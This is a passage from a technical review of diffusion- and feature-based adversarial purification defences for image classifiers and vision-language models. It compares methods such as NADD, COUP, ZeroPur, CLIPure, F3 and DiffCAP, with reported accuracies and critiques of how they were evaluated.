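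*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) instead adds far more noise, nearly 50 times as much relative to the image as DiffPure does on CIFAR-10. That much noise would normally make the diffusion model generate a different image, so NADD steers the denoising towards the input.

The purifier steers towards a random target instead of the input itself. The target lies at a distance between κ_min and κ_max from the input, a region that Nguyen and colleagues call a ring. Each denoising step mixes the diffusion model's own step with a step towards the target. The target's weight falls as the noise falls and is zero below a chosen noise level, so the last steps use only the diffusion model.

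In one of the paper's experiments, leaving the steering on throughout resulted in robust accuracy close to zero, because the purifier stayed too close to the attacked image and the diffusion model rebuilt the attack along with the picture. Switching the steering off earlier raised robust accuracy up to a point, but lowered accuracy on clean images. A larger ring also helped until κ_max reached about 1.0.

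The theory behind the inner edge of the ring is weak, and the experiments are better support for keeping a distance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if κ_min is smaller than 1/(2√(2π)·N), where N is the number of steps, the image ends up further than κ_min from the input with a probability of at least that same number. With N = 38, the largest minimum distance this guarantees is about 0.005, with a guaranteed probability of about half a percent.

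On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, NADD reached 59.52% accuracy under PGD with EOT. DiffPure reached 46.84% in Lee and Kim's tests, and their improved version, which purifies each image eight times, reached 55.82%. On ImageNet, under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, NADD reached 44.23%, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's version and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. NADD also takes about one second per photograph instead of 47.

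Some of this gain may come from unpredictability rather than better purification. Extra noise during denoising raised accuracy under L∞ attacks, but the attacker averaged over 20 random runs and did not know which noise the defender would use. Nguyen and colleagues write that NADD does not rely on obscured gradients, but checking whether unpredictability contributes to the gain would require a test with fixed randomness.

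NADD's ImageNet lead over adversarial training is also uncertain because it was measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.38% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison. Under PGD with EOT, NADD scored 59.52% and the adversarially trained model scored 66.01%. NADD's lead on ImageNet is smaller, at about five points, and could disappear under PGD with EOT.

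## 2024–2026: purifiers steered by the classifier's own features

Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser to match the features of clean originals. From 2024, several groups instead used the classifier while purifying each image, mostly without training anything new. The clean original is not available at that stage, so each method needs a substitute, such as the classifier's current prediction, a blurred copy of the input or a partly written caption.

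### Guidance by classifier confidence

Denoising pulls an image towards more probable regions, but the boundary between two classes can run through such a region, so denoising alone may carry the image across it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, add a push away from the boundary. At each denoising step, their method, COUP, replaces the usual direction ∇ log p(x) with

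∇ log p(x) + λ · ∇ log max_y p(y | x)

The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and makes the image more probable. The second raises the classifier's confidence in whichever class it currently ranks first. The weight λ worked best at 1. COUP also omits the noise that DiffPure adds at the start.

Neither term refers to the clean image. Zhang and colleagues write that turning the attacked image x* back into the clean image x is almost impossible, and that it is unnecessary because a classifier only needs an image with the same label.

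Guidance may strengthen the wrong class if the classifier ranks that class first. Zhang and colleagues' proof that guidance helps covers a one-dimensional case in which the sample starts on the right side of the boundary and the classifier is accurate. An attack on the classifier alone puts the image on the wrong side, where guidance would at first push it further towards the wrong class. They also plotted the classifier's confidence for 14 attacked images on which the unguided purifier had failed, and guidance restored the right label. But they had computed those attacks against the unguided purifier, so the comparison favours the guided one.

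On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, COUP had 90.04% accuracy on clean images and 73.05% under an adaptive AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 89.02% and 70.64% for DiffPure. The test used 512 images, so COUP's gain under attack is about 12 images. The attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, an inexact method that had made DiffPure look much stronger than it was, so 73.05% is probably too high.

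In an experiment on CIFAR-100 using one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, accuracy was 38.67% with a purifier that only made images more probable. Adding guidance from the classifier's confidence raised it to 40.55%.

### Following a blurred copy

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, use a blurred copy of the attacked image as the substitute. (They are a different group from both earlier Liu and colleagues.) They observed that blurring moves an attacked image's features roughly towards those of the original, although it also removes detail that the classifier needs. ZeroPur therefore uses the blurred copy only to find a direction. Its first stage, Guided Shift, repeats the step

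x ← x + η · sign(∇ cos(f(x), f(blur(x))))

where f(x) is the classifier's feature vector, η is a small step size and cos is the cosine similarity. The step has the same form as one in a PGD attack, but it brings the features closer to those of the blurred copy instead of raising the classification loss.

After ten steps, this gives an intermediate image x_g. The second stage, Adaptive Projection, starts again from the attacked image and moves its features further in the direction that the first stage found. It maximises the following product, averaged over several layers l:

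[f_l(x) − f_l(x*)] · [f_l(x_g) − f_l(x*)]

The product keeps growing as the features move away from those of the attacked image, so the features can move past those of x_g. A penalty on perceptual distance from the input limits this movement and mainly protects clean images. The distance is computed from the classifier's activations.

ZeroPur may change each pixel value by up to 1.25 times the attack's budget. Against an attack of 8/255, the limit is 10/255, so a purified pixel can end up 18/255 from its original value.

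The table compares blurring alone with the two stages. The classifiers are a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with an AutoAttack budget of 8/255, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, attacked with a budget of 4/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 76.35% | 29.93% | 71.29% | 60.35% |
| Guided Shift | 49.56% | 58.82% | 63.38% | 65.72% |
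| Both stages | 92.56% | 69.62% | 71.88% | 67.09% |

With Guided Shift alone, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker who knew about the purifier could have lowered accuracy more by leaving the images unchanged, so these attacks evidently targeted only the classifier. Adding feature guidance to blurring raised accuracy by about 40 points on CIFAR-10 but only about seven on ImageNet, where blurring already undid most of the attack.

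Under the BPDA attack, which partly accounts for the purifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.62% to about 39.5%. With a classifier trained on more heavily distorted images, accuracy was about 70%, so the result depends heavily on how well the classifier handles blur.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to make the classifier mislabel the attacked image and to match the image's features to those of its blurred copy, which would leave Guided Shift with no direction to follow. Giving more weight to matching the features made the attack less effective. However, the attack aimed for a wrong label before purification, which a real attacker doesn't need. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

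*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a method that needs no target at all. It looks for a small change δ that moves the image's features in CLIP as far as possible from where they started:

maximise ‖f(x* + δ) − f(x*)‖

With one choice of settings, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 59.75% on clean images and 39.17% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, where the attacker did not know about the defence. The paper also gives an attack objective that includes the defender's gradient step, for an attacker who knows about the defence.

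### More noise where the classifier responds most

To limit the loss of image content, Pei and colleagues have a diffusion purifier add strong noise only where the classifier's activations are large. They assume that an attack does most of its damage there.

At each block of the classifier, they combine the sizes of all channels' activations at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image. A mask M marks every pixel that exceeds a threshold in at least one block. The noisy image is

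x_noisy = M ⊙ x_strong + (1 − M) ⊙ x_weak

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x_strong and x_weak are copies of the attacked image with strong and weak noise. The diffusion model first denoises only the marked area, using the rest of the image as context. Once the noise is equally strong everywhere, it denoises the whole image.

The ImageNet results include DiffPure at several noise levels, which comes close to testing the mask. The classifier is a ResNet-50, and the attack is adaptive PGD with EOT. The numbers in brackets are diffusion times, and longer times add more noise.

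| Where the noise goes | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (0.2) | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| Everywhere (0.3) | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| Everywhere (0.4) | 61.71% | 41.67% |
| Inside the mask (0.4), outside it (0.2) | 74.51% | 60.06% |

Strong noise otherwise lowers accuracy on clean images, but the mask prevented this. The mask may not account for the whole gain, because the method also repeats part of the denoising and averages the classifier's outputs over several runs.

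On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy was 93.16% on clean images. Under adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255, it was 80.45% for AutoAttack and 59.38% for PGD with EOT. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy was 90.04% on clean images and 62.50% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim's purifier was more accurate on clean SVHN images (95.55%) but less accurate under attack (49.65%).

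The 21-point gap between AutoAttack and PGD on CIFAR-10 makes the higher figure hard to trust. The mask may also hide a weakness. An attacker's pixel changes can affect the mask, but because each pixel is either above the threshold or not, the attacker can't use an ordinary gradient to work out how to change it.

Pei and colleagues judged purification by the distance between purified and original images in the classifier's feature space. They rejected pixel distance because attacked images are close to their originals in pixels but still get the wrong label. Their purifier had the smallest feature distance of the methods they compared, on both clean and attacked images. It was also the most accurate purifier in their main PGD tests.

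This partly fills a gap left by Liu and Wei, whose study of diffusion purifiers measured distances in other networks but not in the classifier under attack. The result is consistent with the idea that restoring features restores labels. But a comparison of methods doesn't show whether the individual images with the smallest feature distances are the ones classified correctly. Pei and colleagues also treat a large feature distance as a sign of a wrong prediction, but features can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary.

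### Purifying an embedding instead of an image

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, skip the image and purify the features directly. (The group overlaps with the one behind COUP.) CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. CLIPure changes the picture's embedding z before this comparison:

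z ← z + η · ∇ log p(z)

The update uses only the direction of z, since CLIP ignores its length. CLIPure has two versions. CLIPure-Cos estimates log p(z) from the cosine similarity between z and the embedding of the unfinished caption "a photo of a". CLIPure-Diff estimates it with a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings, treating an embedding as more probable when the model can remove noise from it more accurately.

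The paper originally reported 91.1% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, but Zhang and colleagues explain in a revised version that this was a mistake. Each purification step uses a gradient, so an adaptive attacker has to compute the gradient of that gradient. A setting in their code left out this second computation, so the attack followed an incomplete gradient.

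Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Cos had 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than CLIP without a defence. This attack needs no gradients and uses only the changes in the system's scores as the image is altered.

They argue that CLIPure-Cos hardly purifies anything. The gradient of a cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the current embedding. With a very large step size, the embedding swings back and forth and, after an even number of steps, ends up close to its original direction. This also explains why the method had seemed not to reduce clean accuracy.

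Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.89% accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 3.61% for undefended CLIP. On clean images, it averaged 71.14%, compared with 73.48% for CLIP. Its random noise may have protected it from Square Attack, which relies on comparing scores between queries. Under BPDA, however, its accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The revised paper also compares CLIPure-Diff with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, but this comparison looks unreliable. It gives both models the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, the paper gives their clean CIFAR-10 accuracy as 77.7% and 79.6%.

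CLIPure also has high accuracy in other work. Huang and colleagues compare it with MANI-Pure on CIFAR-10 and list six accuracies for CLIPure, all 83% or higher.

### Restoring attention in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. It splits the image into pieces called visual tokens and, as it generates each word, gives every token a weight. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, tested whether restoring these attention weights also restores the answers. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues behind CLIPure.)

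The experiment used 1,000 image-question pairs and the model InstructBLIP. An attack that did not account for any defence lowered the model's score from 75.95 to 24.88 out of 100. More than one answer to a question can earn credit, such as "light" and "streetlight" for the same object.

Let A(x) be the attention weights on the visual tokens when the model generates the first word of its answer. Zhang and colleagues first took a single step that made the attacked image's attention more like that of the clean original:

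x̂ = x* − γ · sign(∇‖A(x*) − A(x)‖)

The size γ was random, up to a set limit. With a limit of 32/255, the score rose to 45.89, recovering about 41% of the drop caused by the attack. This was only a test of the idea, since a deployed defence has no clean image from which to compute A(x).

To make the defence usable, F3 replaces A(x) with the attention for a copy of the attacked image with random noise added. The final version also makes larger changes to pixels with larger gradients. The table gives the score and the mean squared difference from the clean image's attention.

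| Image | Limit on added change | Attention difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0 | 75.95 |
| Attacked | – | 16.03 | 24.88 |
| Random noise added | 16/255 | 14.92 | 24.80 |
| Random noise added | 32/255 | 12.02 | 31.34 |
| Step towards clean attention | 32/255 | 7.89 | 45.89 |
| Step towards noisy copy's attention | 32/255 | 9.16 | 46.15 |
| Same, with changes scaled by gradient | 32/255 | 7.82 | 54.74 |

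Answers were generally better when attention was closer to the original, but not always. Random noise of up to 16/255 brought attention slightly closer to the original without improving the answers. The step towards clean attention and the final version of F3 left attention almost equally far from the original, but their scores were nine points apart.

The clean image's attention was also no better as a target than the noisy copy's, with otherwise identical rules scoring 45.89 and 46.15 respectively. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from disturbing the attack at sensitive pixels rather than from recovering the original attention pattern. The attention figures need some caution because the experiment with clean attention gives 10.31 for the attacked images, while the others give 16.03.

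F3 does not restore the pixels. Zhang and colleagues note that its outputs look noisier than the attacked images. Its largest permitted change is 32/255, four times the common attack budget. It also lowered the score on clean images from 75.95 to 63.26.

An adaptive test of F3 used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on another vision-language model, LLaVA-v1.5 7B. The model scored 76.19 on clean images. Under attack, it scored 60.23 with F3, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 33.02 with JPEG compression. The test used 20 attack steps instead of 100 and ten random runs per step instead of 20 to save time. The F3 defence itself computes a gradient, so the result depends on whether the attack handled that gradient properly.

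JPEG compression is also a weak baseline against an attacker who expects it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several defences on 60 web shop pages of the kind an AI agent might read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Diffusion purification can still restore more answers than F3. On InstructBLIP, DiffPure scored 61.64 and F3 scored 52.52. But DiffPure took about 50 times as long as answering without a defence, while F3 took about four times.

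### Using embeddings to decide when to stop adding noise

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, use features only to choose the amount of noise. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise to the attacked image in small steps. It stops when the embeddings φ of two successive versions are similar enough:

cos(φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+1})) ≥ τ

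An image whose embedding stops changing early gets less noise than one whose embedding keeps changing, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image.

To set the threshold τ, Fu and colleagues add noise to pairs of clean and attacked images. They find the first noise level at which the two groups' similarity scores follow the same distribution, and set τ to the clean images' average score at that level. The threshold may therefore depend on the attack used to make the pairs.

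They also prove that enough noise makes the original label the most likely one. If p_A and p_B are bounds on how often the noisy *clean* image gets the right label and the runner-up, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least

σ = 2‖x* − x‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is the certified radius from randomised smoothing, solved for σ. An attack that changes every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 12. With p_A at 90% and p_B at 10%, σ would have to be about 9.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would hide the picture completely, so the classifier could not be right 90% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how DiffCAP could work against attacks of that size.

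The stopping rule has a similar problem. Fu and colleagues show that successive embeddings become more alike as noise increases, but they would also do so once the noise had erased the picture. The rule detects when the embedding stops changing, and a stable embedding is not necessarily close to the clean image's embedding.

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP with three vision-language models on six datasets. They report that the models consistently described images and answered questions better with DiffCAP than with other defences, and that DiffCAP was competitive at classification.

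### What a purifier gains and loses by using the classifier

The main argument for training on pixels is that a pixel loss doesn't involve a classifier, so one purifier can protect many classifiers. In Pei and colleagues' tests, DiffPure used a diffusion model trained without a classifier to protect both a WideResNet-28-10 and a larger WideResNet-70-16. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% with each. Under PGD with EOT, it was 56.84% with the smaller classifier and 51.13% with the larger one.

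Earlier ablations also support keeping a pixel term, which helped preserve clean accuracy in Xu and colleagues' purifier and protect new classifiers in Zhou and colleagues' JATP. Clean accuracy matters because it is usually unknown which images have been attacked, so the purifier has to process all of them.

COUP and ZeroPur need no retraining for a new classifier, but they need its gradients for every image, so a service that purifies images for models it can't inspect could not use either method. Their settings also may not carry over from one classifier to another. For ZeroPur on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues made the perceptual penalty ten times stronger for a WideResNet than for a ResNet-18. The best amount of blur also depended on how the classifier had been trained.

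Relying on the classifier can also help an attacker. Someone who has the classifier can predict how the purifier will move an image, then choose an image that will end up with the wrong label. This requires differentiating through the defender's gradient steps, which takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong, so a weak attack can make such a defence look strong. In the revised CLIPure paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the result with a gradient-free attack. If that attack does more damage than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. The check should include several attacks, since CLIPure-Diff's accuracy was high under Square Attack but close to zero under BPDA.
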